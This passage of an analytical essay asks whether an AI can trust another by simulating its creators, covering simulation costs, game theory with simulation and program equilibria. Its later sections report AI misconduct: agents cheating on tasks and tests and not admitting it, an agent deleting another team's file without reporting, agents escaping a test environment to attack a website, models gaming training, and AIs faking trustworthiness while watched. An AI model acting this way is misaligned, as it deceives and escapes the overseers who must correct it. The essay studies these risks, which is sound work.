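B could use far less computing by simulating only 100,000 people in full, such as AI researchers, their managers, and the officials who regulate them. At the same rate, that takes 10^30 operations per run. But the other ten billion people still have to vote, buy things and appear in the news. Bostrom called simplified versions of people "shadow-people" and thought it unclear how much less computing they would need than full people. If each needed a thousandth as much, together they would take 10^32 operations, 100 times as many as the 100,000 people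 simulated in full. Their share of the computing would be small only if each needed about a millionth as much as a full person, or if B could replace whole populations with statistics.

The creators' computers would add to the computation required. Bostrom noted that a simulation might have to represent computers down to their logic elements, and that machines might eventually take more computation to simulate than brains. If the creators used 10^32 operations to train and test their AI models, repeating that work would add only a thousandth to the computation needed to simulate everyone, but it would take 100 times as much as simulating the 100,000. B could run the same programs directly on its own hardware instead of simulating the chips, but it would still have to repeat the training if it wanted to examine the resulting AI.

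Runs can also share part of their history, which is why Tallinn's superintelligences search a branching tree. If 1,000 runs of 30 years share their first 25 years, B simulates those years once and then simulates 1,000 different five-year endings. The total falls from 30,000 simulated years to 5,025.

The saving makes the results less reliable, because a wrong guess about the first 25 years affects every ending. Suppose 90 percent of all possible histories produce a faithful successor, but the rate varies between openings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The table shows what happens if B divides its 1,000 endings equally among different numbers of openings.

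| Separate openings | Simulated years | Standard error of B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,025 | 20 percentage points |
| 10 | 5,250 | 6 points |
| 100 | 7,500 | 2 points |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 point |

With 100 openings, B does a quarter of the work that 1,000 separate runs would take and loses only about one point of precision. Using one opening instead of ten saves very little work and gives B much less information.

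### Physical detail

These totals leave out the physical world around the people and their computers. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) calculates the energy needed to include it. The calculation combines the holographic principle, which limits the information in a region of space by its surface area, with a law of thermodynamics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. A colder computer needs less energy, and Vazza generously assumed one as cold as empty space.

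Describing the visible universe down to the Planck length, the smallest scale in known physics, would take 3.5 × 10^124 bits and about 10^30 times as much energy as the universe contains. Describing the Earth alone would take 9.8 × 10^74 bits, and each time step of simulating it would use as much energy as converting more than 100,000 Suns entirely into energy.

Vazza also considered a coarser simulation of Earth, detailed enough to agree with every experiment humans have done. Neutrinos, particles that can pass straight through the planet, determine how fine the simulation must be. The most energetic ones detected so far require a resolution of about 10^-21 centimeters. Storing this Earth takes 1.65 × 10^51 bits, and setting it up takes only as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes.

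Running it is much harder. A neutrino crosses one grain in about 4 × 10^-32 seconds, so every simulated second needs more than 10^31 steps. The fastest computer Vazza considered, a black hole, would take 4.2 × 10^13 seconds to simulate one second. Vazza converts this to 14 million years, but it is about 1.3 million. At that speed, 30 simulated years would take roughly 100,000 times the present age of the universe. Splitting the work among more processors wouldn't help, because they would have to share the same energy and each would run more slowly. Even with steps as long as 10^-20 seconds, near the shortest interval anyone has measured directly, the computer could need up to 10,000 seconds for each simulated second.

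B does not need to simulate neutrinos passing through the Earth's core to find out whether a laboratory will cut corners on safety. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that simulating the universe down to the quantum level was infeasible. He proposed that simulators leave out the inside of the Earth, compress distant stars, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks through a microscope. In his FAQ, he says Vazza's paper misses this point.

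Vazza considered a simulation of brains alone, but argued that people who share a world need a consistent model of it, and that once they do physical experiments, the model soon becomes as demanding as simulating a whole planet. Edge and Brown (2026) replied in a commentary, and in their essay about it, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they call this an assertion rather than an argument. They think observations have to agree only where somebody makes them. This seems right for B. If a simulated physicist switches on a neutrino detector, B can use its knowledge of physics to supply a suitable reading without computing the rest of the planet.

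### What coarseness does to accuracy

Bostrom's standard is that the people inside a simulation shouldn't notice anything wrong. If they do, he suggests, the simulator can edit their memories or go back a few seconds and try again. B needs more than this, because it needs to find out what the real creators would have done. Editing the memory of a laboratory's director could change the decision B is trying to observe. The people inside might also notice nothing wrong even though their elections, prices and newspapers differed from the real ones in ways that affected how they built AI.

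How much detail B needs depends on what B is trying to learn. Vazza mentions earlier work showing that about 10^17 bits are enough to describe statistically how matter in the universe gathers into a web of galaxies, compared with the 10^124 bits needed to describe everything. But that statistical description can't be used to predict where a particular planet will be. A coarse birth simulation would likewise reveal more about civilizations like A's in general than about the one that built A.

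Suppose B can perform 10^38 operations. It can do 1,000 runs with the full population, or 100 million with only 100,000 people if simulating the background takes almost no computation. Using the smaller runs reduces the random error from about one percentage point to 0.003. But if leaving out most of humanity makes the AIs look faithful five points too often, doing more of these runs won't remove that error. B could instead do a few hundred full runs, repeat each with the smaller population, and use the average difference to correct the results of many more small runs. This corrects only the errors that the full runs don't share.

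B might be able to answer some questions without simulating people. A programmer can know that a chess program will make only legal moves without knowing which ones it will choose. If B only wants to know whether the creators would have rewarded an AI for deceiving strangers, a model of their habits and incentives may be enough. This could save an enormous amount of computation, but B would have to know in advance which facts about the creators mattered.

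### How the price of simulation affects trust

A reliable simulation can also change how the other side behaves, because an agent that expects someone to check it has less reason to cheat. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied this effect in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023). In their model, one player can give up an amount c of its payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, and then makes its best response.

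In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and an AI belonging to a company called Bobble offers to invest it. If Alice accepts and the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If the AI betrays her, she loses all her savings and Bobble gains $150,000. If she declines, nobody gains anything. Without simulation, Alice expects betrayal and declines. Bobble then lets her see part of the AI's code, so that she can pay a programmer to simulate it. The AI either can't tell whether she has done this or can't react to it.

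The table shows the most cooperative equilibrium at each cost, where neither player gains by switching alone.

| Cost of simulating (c) | What Alice does | How often Bobble betrays | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below zero (someone pays her to simulate) | Always simulates | Never | More than $25,000 |
| Between $0 and $20,000 | Simulates five times in six, otherwise trusts blindly | c divided by $100,000 | $25,000 − 1.25c |
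| Above $20,000 | Walks out | At least 20 percent of the time | $0 |

If a simulation costs $7,000, Bobble betrays Alice 7 percent of the time, and she gains $16,250 on average. Simulating saves her from a $100,000 loss in 7 percent of cases, which is worth exactly the $7,000 she pays. Cooperation would gain her $25,000, but trust breaks down once the cost passes $20,000 because she also has to allow for some betrayal. A low cost makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because even when simulating is free, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice expects betrayal and walks out without simulating. That equilibrium exists at every higher cost too.

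When simulation gets cheaper, Bobble betrays Alice less often, but Alice simulates just as often as before. If she trusts blindly one time in six, Bobble can expect $25,000 from betraying her, the same as from cooperating, whatever she pays to simulate. In this game, the rate of betrayal is the cost of simulating divided by the loss from betrayal. If B's simulations cost a ten-thousandth of what A could take from it, A would betray B one time in 10,000.

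That result assumes that the simulation is always right. If it misses a fraction e of betrayals, Bobble can expect to gain e × $150,000 by betraying Alice, even if she simulates every time. When e is above one in six, that is more than the $25,000 Bobble gets from cooperating, so even a free simulation can't deter it. A birth simulation could easily miss more than one in six, since it covers A's creators and early life instead of the decision A is about to make.

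For games in which the only obstacle is that one player can't trust the other, Kovařík and colleagues proved that sufficiently cheap simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both, apart from certain games with tied payoffs. In other games it can hurt one or both of them. If two players compete for a fixed prize, for example by guessing each other's number, it can help only the one who simulates. It can also hurt that player. Suppose A and B choose between these options, with B's payoff first:

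| | A yields | A insists |
|---|---|---|
| **B yields** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **B insists** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, A does better by yielding, whatever B does, so B insists and gets a payoff of 2. But if A knows that B will predict its choice by simulating it and then adapt, A can bargain harder by insisting. B then does best to yield and gets only 1, while A's payoff rises from 1 to 2.

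Easy simulation can leave both players worse off. Suppose two partners are considering a joint business in which one would keep the profits in a password-protected account. If the other can easily simulate that partner choosing the password, it can steal the money, so the partner never agrees to the business and both lose the profits. The same problem would arise if a birth simulation revealed A's security weaknesses along with its creators' values. In some games, everyone does best when simulation takes a moderate amount of resources, and in general it is computationally hard to tell whether simulation will help.

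The simulated player may also leave its choice to a random process that nobody can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies this case. This type of simulation can leave the players better or worse off than the earlier type, depending on the game. It can increase cooperation when partial trust is an option, so B might begin by trading a small part of its resources. It fails if the other player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own, as A would if B handed over its resources first. The paper leaves to future work a simulator that learns from several random samples, which is close to what B does when it runs A's birth 1,000 times.

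### Simulating or rebuilding

If A is as powerful as Bostrom's planet-sized computer, it does 10^42 operations every second. Shutting it down for one second to replace it would waste 10,000 times as much computing as B's 1,000 full-population runs would use. Simulating A for one second would take just as much, even without the endless nesting that arises if A is also simulating B. For agents of this size, the proposer was probably right that simulating the creators takes less computing than simulating the agent, provided that synapse-level detail is enough.

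Two small agents, however, could build each other new hardware far sooner than they could run the simulations. Bostrom cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 operations per second. It would need about 3 billion years for the 1,000 full-population runs, and more than 30,000 years even with only 100,000 people per run.

Nobody has estimated the resources needed to rebuild a large agent. A might keep working until its replacement was ready and lose almost no computing time. But it would need a second planet-sized machine, unless the agents could move the old hardware into the new agent piece by piece. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that proving source code takes a lot of resources only if agents have to repeat the whole process for every new partner. An agent already running on hardware that can attest to its code could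 prove that code with far fewer resources, if the partner trusted the hardware.

Origin verification also requires more than computing. B has to check A's record, and might use far more resources on telescopes for that than on the simulations.

When the stakes are high, the reliability of each method may matter more than the difference in how much computation they need. Suppose B's simulations would leave a 10 percent chance of betrayal and a rebuild would leave 1 percent, and that betrayal would deprive B of its planet-sized computer for a year, or about 3 × 10^49 operations. Choosing the rebuild would then save B an expected loss of nearly 3 × 10^48 operations, about a month of the computer's running time. B should choose it if the extra computation it needs is less than that. Making this comparison requires knowing how well a simulated birth predicts a mature agent's behavior, which nobody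 can yet measure.

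## What the creators reveal about the agent they built

B can learn a great deal about A's creators from a birth simulation, but B has to trust A itself. How much this evidence reveals about A depends partly on when B stops the simulation.

### Where to stop the simulation

Suppose B stops each run just before the simulated humans switch on their AI. B then knows how those people reasoned about cooperation and what they hoped to build, but not whether they succeeded. B can draw conclusions about A only by assuming that A is a faithful successor.

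That assumption limits B's confidence however closely B watches the humans. Let v be the probability that the creators' values favor cooperating with a partner they expect to cooperate, f the probability that A is faithful, and u the probability that an unfaithful A would be a conditional cooperator anyway. The probability that A is a conditional cooperator is then

fv + (1 − f)u.

If v is 80 percent, f is 50 percent and u is 10 percent, the result is 45 percent. Certainty that the creators had cooperative values would raise it only to 55 percent. Keeping v at 80 percent and increasing f to 90 percent would raise it to 73 percent.

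An agent that is unfaithful to its creators may still cooperate with other agents. A paperclip maximizer doesn't care about its creators' wishes, but it will cooperate if that gets it more paperclips, for example because the other side's choice depends on its own. B may therefore need to know how A makes decisions as much as what A values.

If B keeps the simulation running, it can examine the new AI instead of assuming that the humans succeeded. But B then has to predict what that AI would do by running it or analyzing its program, which raises the same difficulties as reading A's code. An AI that suspects it is in a simulation can behave well while it thinks someone is watching. B would also be hosting a powerful agent that might try to escape.

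A thought experiment from the forum discussions shows how hard such a judgment can be. Humans hold a paperclip maximizer in a sealed computer and offer to release it if it will give them half the universe. The AI has a reason to make its mind easy to read, so that the humans can see it would keep the bargain, but it has an even stronger reason to make its mind only look easy to read. If the humans understand most of what they see and settle for a 50 percent chance of honesty, they release honest and treacherous AIs alike, and the treacherous ones get twice as many paperclips.

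The thought experiment's author concluded that people who could read a mind well enough to make this bargain safely could probably have built a trustworthy AI in the first place. A similar objection applies to B. If B can tell whether a newly built superintelligence is faithful, it may be able to skip the simulation and judge A directly. The simulation helps most if B can understand the young AI, which is simpler and runs on B's own machine, but can't understand the mature A.

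### Early versions, methods and success rates

B could examine the AI at an early stage, while it is still too weak to be very dangerous. But B would then learn less about A, which may have rewritten itself many times since. If each of 1,000 rewrites had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing how A treats strangers, there would be only a 37 percent chance that none of them changed it. If the chance per rewrite were 1 in 10,000, that figure would rise to 90 percent.

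A has a reason to keep the risk low, because a version of itself with different goals would stop pursuing its present ones. But it has no such reason to preserve a habit it considers a mistake. An early A might cooperate because it learned to imitate cooperative people, then stop cooperating once it realized that defecting served its goals better.

B can also judge the creators' methods. B probably understands AI much better than they did, so it might notice that their training rewarded deception even if they missed it. It can check whether they tested the AI in situations where betrayal would have benefited it, and how they responded when it failed. B can do all this without running the finished superintelligence. But finding a flaw is easier than showing that there are none, especially when the method is a learning process whose results are hard to predict.

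B might also estimate how often creators like these succeed by letting many runs continue and counting the faithful successors, but it has to classify each AI correctly. Suppose 60 percent are faithful, and B's test passes 95 percent of the faithful ones and 30 percent of the others. Then 69 percent pass, so B overestimates the creators' success rate if it counts every AI that passes as faithful.

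B can correct the estimate if it knows how often its test is wrong. To find out, it could build some treacherous AIs on purpose and see how many the test catches. But the AIs in the simulation may hide their intentions in ways B didn't think to build into its own, so analyzing an agent is still difficult even when B wants only an average.

### Wei Dai's two designers

A faithful successor should reassure B only if its creators would have cooperated. Wei Dai explored the possibility that they would not have, in the LessWrong discussion of two designers whose AIs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with their code hidden. Before that game, a very powerful being called Omega gives each AI challenges to face alone, including Newcomb's problem, and the results count toward its designer's score.

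Dai thought that designers who would defect in person should also make their AIs defect. If the other AI can't see the code, changing that code won't affect what the other AI does. But the designers also want an AI that takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, where Omega predicts its choice. An agent that uses timeless decision theory would do this, but it might also cooperate in the final game, so its designer would have to add an exception telling it to defect.

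Dai looked for a rule that needed no exceptions and suggested that the AI do what its creator would have wanted. Dai imagined a creator with unlimited time and computing power writing a table of the best response to every situation the AI could face. The AI tries to work out which response the table would list for its own situation.

An AI that follows this rule inherits its creator's way of making decisions as well as their goals. If the creator used timeless decision theory while writing the code, the AI acts as though it used that theory too. If the creator considered only what each choice would cause, the AI defects in the prisoner's dilemma. It still takes only the closed box, though, because its code causes Omega's later prediction.

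Another participant objected that human creators' brains don't run any decision theory. Dai replied that the AI could approximate a person with a selection of possible decision theories, beliefs and goals. The participant also warned that an AI that starts with a faulty decision method may never fully recover, because it would use that method to decide how to improve itself.

B therefore has to find out exactly what A inherited. If the simulated humans usually defect against strangers, A would defect too if it kept both their goals and their way of deciding, but it might cooperate if it kept their goals and adopted a better way of deciding.

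In Dai's game, designers who defect would probably build AIs that defect, because they know which game the AI will play, receive its score and can build exactly what they want. None of these conditions may hold for real creators. They may never have considered how their AI would treat an alien superintelligence, and the AI's behavior could be a side effect of training it to write software or answer questions.

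### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought Dai had missed a connection between the two designers. Dai predicted that both would defect because their choices were independent, but reached that prediction by applying the same argument to both. Although their choices are physically separate, the designers will reach the same answer if they use the same reasoning, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

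Yudkowsky also argued that anyone who predicts that strangers will defect is already guessing what the strangers' code does without having read it. If agents make their choices for many unrelated reasons, those choices have little connection to each other, and even an agent using timeless decision theory should defect. It should also defect if the other agent's designer probably thought they could get away with adding an exception. B could check for this in its simulation of A's creators.

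Dai answered with the example of a designer whose brain injury makes him defect but doesn't affect his ability to build AIs. If everyone else builds cooperative AIs, his AI takes their resources. Dai also doubted that evolution would produce many creatures that use timeless decision theory. An AI that knew nothing about an alien AI's makers would have to estimate what share of the universe's AI builders use that theory, and Dai expected the share to be low enough that the AI would defect. A birth simulation could replace that estimate with evidence about the particular makers. Yudkowsky thought that many different starting points would lead to timeless decision theory, and that AIs could calculate the share better than people could.

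They also discussed whether an AI that begins by considering only the effects of its choices would rewrite itself. In Yudkowsky's example, such an AI does so at 7 a.m. The new version uses timeless decision theory with anyone who examines its code after 7 a.m., because the rewrite affects what they see, but not with someone who examined the code at 6:59. Yudkowsky thought most people would find this distinction absurd. Dai argued that an AI that always defects in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma wouldn't adopt timeless decision theory unless it could give others trustworthy evidence that it had done so. It might still rewrite itself to do better in Newcomb's problem, but the new version would go on defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

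The example creates a serious problem for origin verification. B's simulation starts from facts about the decades before A existed, so an A with this history would treat B as someone who looked before 7 a.m. A would regard B's decision as already fixed by A's creators and would defect, even if B had simulated those creators perfectly. B can expect cooperation only if A sees its own choice as linked to the simulated AI's choice, or intrinsically values honoring a partner's trust.

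B's decision also needs to depend on what A would do. If B stops the simulation early and trusts any agent that these humans might have built, A gets the same treatment whether it would cooperate or defect. An A that cares only about its payoff then has no reason to cooperate. B's test has to distinguish versions of A that would cooperate from versions that would betray B, and studying the creators alone may not be enough to do that.

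### What a developer's name predicts

Tests of current AI models give some idea of how much a maker's identity reveals about its agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the average share of runs in which AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

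The table combines results from the tracker with others reported in 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news article about it.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
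| SpaceX | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Someone who knew only that Google had made a model couldn't tell whether to expect cheating in one run out of 12 or in nearly two out of three. The developer's name still gives some indication, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven models that cheated least. But a developer's record can change between models. In July, according to the same article, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

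An earlier set of tests showed less variation within each company. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to catch models breaking the rules of its cybersecurity tests. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports that three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of runs, and two Anthropic models in 7.8 to 9.1 percent. With 475 runs per model, the differences among OpenAI's three could be due to chance. The institute treats its figures as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. Asking the models wasn't reliable either, since they didn't always admit to breaking the rules.

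The institute thought that cheating depended largely on training techniques, not only on how capable the model was. If so, B would probably learn more from the creators' methods than from their identity or stated values. These tests are only indirect evidence about A, however, because a model that cheats on a software task might still keep an agreement with another agent.

### Different results from the same methods

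Even a full account of the creators' methods may leave B uncertain, because the same methods can produce different agents. A developer might train ten models, including A, with the same data and settings, changing only the random numbers. If all ten cheat in 8 percent of runs, B can expect A to cheat occasionally. If nine never cheat and one cheats in 80 percent of runs, the average is still 8 percent, but A is either very safe or very dangerous.

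Gray Swan's results can't distinguish these possibilities, because each figure describes a single finished model. Google's models also differ in more than their random numbers. To measure the effect of chance, a developer would have to repeat the same training several times and give every resulting model the same tests. This would be extremely expensive for the largest models, but a B with enough computing power for birth simulations could do it as part of them.

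Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for hidden misbehavior, introduces a framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The lab notes that discussion of these pressures still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. Reliable measurements might let B predict how often a training method goes wrong without analyzing every agent it produces.

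### Agents that influence their own making

An AI may also affect how its training turns out. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, reported that GLM-5.3, a language model from China, occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models. For example, it sometimes reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training could reinforce the misbehavior. The researchers noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests at Apollo Research. They hadn't tried to provoke this reasoning, and the tests didn't mention training or future models.

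GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. But a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training, keep its goals and act on them afterward. The developers would see only good behavior and might wrongly conclude that the model had the goals they wanted. If B watched the developers and not the model's reasoning, it could make the same mistake.

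Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is another example. According to *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026), it reasoned in detail about how a common training method reinforces different behaviors. Cam suggests that developers remove information about specific training environments, tests and oversight from their models' training text. B could check whether A's creators did this, since A would have had more trouble gaming its training if it knew less about it.

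Højmark and Newman argue that researchers should look for this reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model. This is one of the better arguments for examining an agent's origin. A mature A may have learned to conceal why it behaved well, while an earlier version might still have written its reasons down. To find those reasons, B would have to simulate A's training too, or obtain a genuine record of what A wrote during it.

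An agent's behavior can also change after training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When they saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too, and 34 percent did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

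The effect carried over to a different problem, where agents had no teammates' submissions to copy. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Vaid varied what the agents saw, so how developers had built the agents can't explain these differences.

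These agents had seen the cheating only recently, and restarting them might have removed its influence. A mature agent A could remember everything it had seen and rewrite itself in response. If A had spent centuries among agents that prospered by cheating, B could simulate A's creation perfectly and still misjudge it.

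## Deciding whether to cooperate

Suppose B has checked A's record, simulated the humans who built A, and concluded that A is kind. A's kindness alone could still be a reason for B to defect. With Yudkowsky's payoffs, if A will cooperate no matter what, B gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting.

### Why a kind partner is not enough

B needs to know how much A's choice depends on B's. Let x be the probability that A cooperates if B cooperates, and y the probability that A cooperates if B defects. B can expect 3x points from cooperating and 5y + 2(1 − y), or 2 + 3y, from defecting. Cooperating is better only if x − y is more than 2/3.

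Evidence that A is kind can raise both the probability that A will cooperate if B cooperates and the probability that A will cooperate if B defects. Suppose B thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A is a conditional cooperator that will predict B's choice correctly, and a 40 percent chance that A cooperates with everyone. B can then be certain of getting 3 points by cooperating, because either kind of agent would cooperate too. But B can expect 3.2 points from defecting, because A may cooperate anyway. If the chances were 80 and 20 percent instead, B could expect only 2.6 points from defecting, so cooperating would be better.

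B should therefore watch how the simulated humans treat people who cheat them. If the humans always forgive cheating, a faithful successor might too, and B would gain by exploiting that successor.

On the AXRP podcast, Caspar Oesterheld gave a reason to hesitate before exploiting a partner that looks naive. He imagined a player who picks a program at random from a list. The program at the bottom of the list cooperates with everyone. The one above it cooperates only with agents that cooperate with the bottom program, and each program higher up tests how an agent treats the one just below. An agent that meets the bottom program may be inside a test run by the program above it, and if so, defecting would lose it that program's cooperation. Daniel Filan, the host, worried about where such caution would end, since most things an agent encounters, such as water bottles, aren't agents. Oesterheld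 accepted that an agent has to judge whether anyone is likely to be testing it. A test is at least more plausible with a superintelligence that somebody designed than with a water bottle.

### How sure B has to be

Now suppose B has ruled out that A cooperates with everyone. A matches B's choice with probability r, and otherwise defects. Let R be B's payoff from mutual cooperation, P its payoff from mutual defection, and S its payoff from cooperating alone. If B cooperates, it can expect rR + (1 − r)S. If B defects, A defects in either case and B gets P. B should cooperate if

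r > (P − S)/(R − S).

With payoffs of 3, 2 and 0, r has to be more than 2/3.

If A's creators favored conditional cooperation, r depends on whether A's data is true, B's simulation is accurate and A is a faithful successor. Suppose B is 90 percent sure of each, and the three are independent. Then r is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, and B should cooperate. If B is only 85 percent sure of each, r is about 0.61 and B should defect.

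Even in the favorable case, cooperating earns B an average of only 0.19 points more than defecting (2.19 compared with 2). Checking is worthwhile only if it uses up less than that.

The three kinds of failure may also overlap, because false data can make a simulation inaccurate. If B is 90 percent sure of each link, r could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent, depending on how much the failures overlap. That whole range is above 2/3, so B doesn't need to know whether the failures are independent. If B is only 85 percent sure of each link, r could be anywhere from 55 to 85 percent. Part of that range is below 2/3, so B would need to know more about the overlap.

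However, A must also predict B correctly. If B is 90 percent sure of this too, and all four links are independent, r falls to about 0.66, just below the threshold. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, shows how a well-meaning agent can fail at this step. The post calls an agent nice if it won't try to exploit an opponent it believes will cooperate. One example is BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for one second and defects if the simulation hasn't finished. Another program could correctly conclude that BudgetBot is nice and cooperate, but BudgetBot would still defect if it ran out of time. Similarly, A might have excellent creators but too little computing power to simulate B's creators.

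The threshold also depends on the stakes. On AXRP, Oesterheld used a game in which each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. The table compares this game with Yudkowsky's game and with Alice's decision whether to trust Bobble's AI with her savings.

| Game | Mutual cooperation (R) | Mutual defection or no deal (P) | Lone cooperation (S) | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
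| Oesterheld's | $3 | $1 | $0 | 33% |
| Alice's | $25,000 | $0 | −$100,000 | 80% |

An r of 0.61 is enough to cooperate in Oesterheld's game, but 0.73 is too low for Alice. If B could lose everything it owns by trusting A, B may need far better evidence than a birth simulation can give.

### When each agent simulates the other

B can avoid the endless regress of two agents simulating each other by simulating A's creators instead. But the regress returns when B tries to predict what A will do now, because A's choice depends on its prediction of B, which depends on B's prediction of A.

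In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simple remedy. With some small probability ε, a program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

Suppose A and B both follow this rule with ε set to 1 percent. B will probably simulate A, which will probably simulate B, and so on, but each simulated agent has a 1 percent chance of cooperating without running a simulation. When one does, every agent above it copies that choice, so A and B both cooperate. B needs an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 99, and has less than a 1 percent chance of needing more than 500.

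Oesterheld compares the rule to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The new rule works similarly within a single game, with simulations in place of rounds.

An agent that always defects gains little from a partner that follows this rule. With ε at 1 percent, it gets an average of 2.03 points, compared with the 3 it would get by following the rule too. A larger ε saves computation but makes the rule easier to exploit. At 10 percent, B needs only nine simulations on average, but a constant defector gets 2.3 points. At one third, the defector gets 3 points, the same as it would by following the rule, so it no longer has a reason to cooperate.

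The two agents don't have to use the same method, which helps if their creators never had any contact. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers how programs of different kinds treat each other. Suppose A searches for a proof that B will cooperate if A does, and B follows the ε rule. The proof is easy to find because B either cooperates outright or copies A. A therefore cooperates, and so does B.

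Running 99 nested simulations of a superintelligence would still be a huge task. B would have to keep each simulated agent in memory while it waited for the result from the level below. Filan thought this seemed wasteful. Oesterheld replied on AXRP that a program could analyze the pattern first. If B recognizes that A follows the same rule, it can tell that any answer from the bottom level will pass up unchanged, so it doesn't need to run the simulations.

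The simple rule doesn't work with three agents. If each simulates both of the others and ε is 1 percent, every simulation starts an average of 1.98 new ones, so the tenth level alone has more than 900. Simulating only one partner, chosen at random, doesn't always work either. If B simulates A and sees it defect, A may have defected only to punish C for defecting first, so B can't tell which of them to punish.

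Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, found a way around this. Their programs use a shared sequence of random numbers to decide at the start how many levels of simulation to run. Each simulated program receives a later part of the sequence, which gives it fewer levels to run, so the process always ends. A program can't tell whether it is being simulated, or how many levels lie above it, so it can't behave well only when it is being tested.

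Cooper and colleagues proved that their programs can sustain any outcome that is better for every player than the worst the others could force on it, provided all the programs share the same random numbers. Without shared numbers, the programs can sustain only some of these outcomes. Agents from different galaxies would need a source of random numbers that none of them could control, perhaps fluctuations in the light of a distant star.

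These rules require each program to have the other's code, or at least be able to run it. B may have only the young AI from its simulation of A's birth. It could have that AI play against a stand-in for B, but the AI might notice that the stand-in isn't real. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a similar weakness in its first attempt, which tested whether a program was nice by simulating how it would play against an opponent that always cooperates.

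A dishonest program can beat this test by first running its opponent with a blank in place of its own code. If the opponent always cooperates, it will cooperate even with the blank. The dishonest program then infers that it is probably being tested, and cooperates. The real tester crashes when run this way because it has no code to examine, so the dishonest program defects. The post concludes that a program can always spot a test that uses a naive opponent. To prevent this, B's stand-in would have to examine its partner as carefully as B does, which brings back the nested simulations B was trying to avoid.

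### Handing control to a simulated civilization

The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied a similar idea to whole civilizations in a thought experiment about which AIs would be good successors to humanity. Humans simulate an Earth-like planet, wait for evolution to produce a civilization slightly less mature than their own, then show its people the real world and hand over control to them. Because the new rulers run on computers, they think much faster than humans and could survive an ecological disaster. Christiano expected them to find it easier to build an AI that shares their values.

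If every civilization did this, each would give up its own world and receive one from whoever was simulating it. He thought this exchange would be much better for everyone than a 10 percent chance of extinction. But a selfish civilization could accept a new world and keep its old one. So the simulators would first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to someone else, and give control only to those who would. If one civilization in ten passed, the simulators would need about ten times as many simulations.

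A commenter pointed out that the people who receive control must be selective too. If they would hand their world to any civilization at all, giving them control would be no better than giving it to a civilization chosen at random, because such a civilization would end up with it. So the simulators have to judge whether the simulated people would be good at judging others, including whether those others are good judges themselves.

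The same commenter objected that each nested simulation has to be smaller than the one containing it. If the simulators can spend 1 percent of their computing power on another civilization, that civilization has at most a hundredth of their power, and a third civilization simulated inside it would have at most a ten-thousandth. If each simulation had to be perfect, control could pass only to ever smaller civilizations.

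A defender of the idea replied that the simulators could fake the result of the inner simulation, because a person who believes they have seen the output of an enormous computation takes about as much computing to simulate as any other person. The commenter answered that a civilization capable of such simulations would already be doing much of its thinking on machines, so the simulators would have to predict how an alien society had changed. The defender thought the simulators could learn a great deal by testing the simulated people under many conditions, and might recruit some of them to explain their society.

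B could use the same trick by telling a simulated successor of A's creators that its partner has passed every test, then seeing whether the successor cooperates. B wouldn't have to simulate A simulating B, and would learn what A does after reaching a favorable conclusion. But B still wouldn't know whether the real A would reach that conclusion about B.

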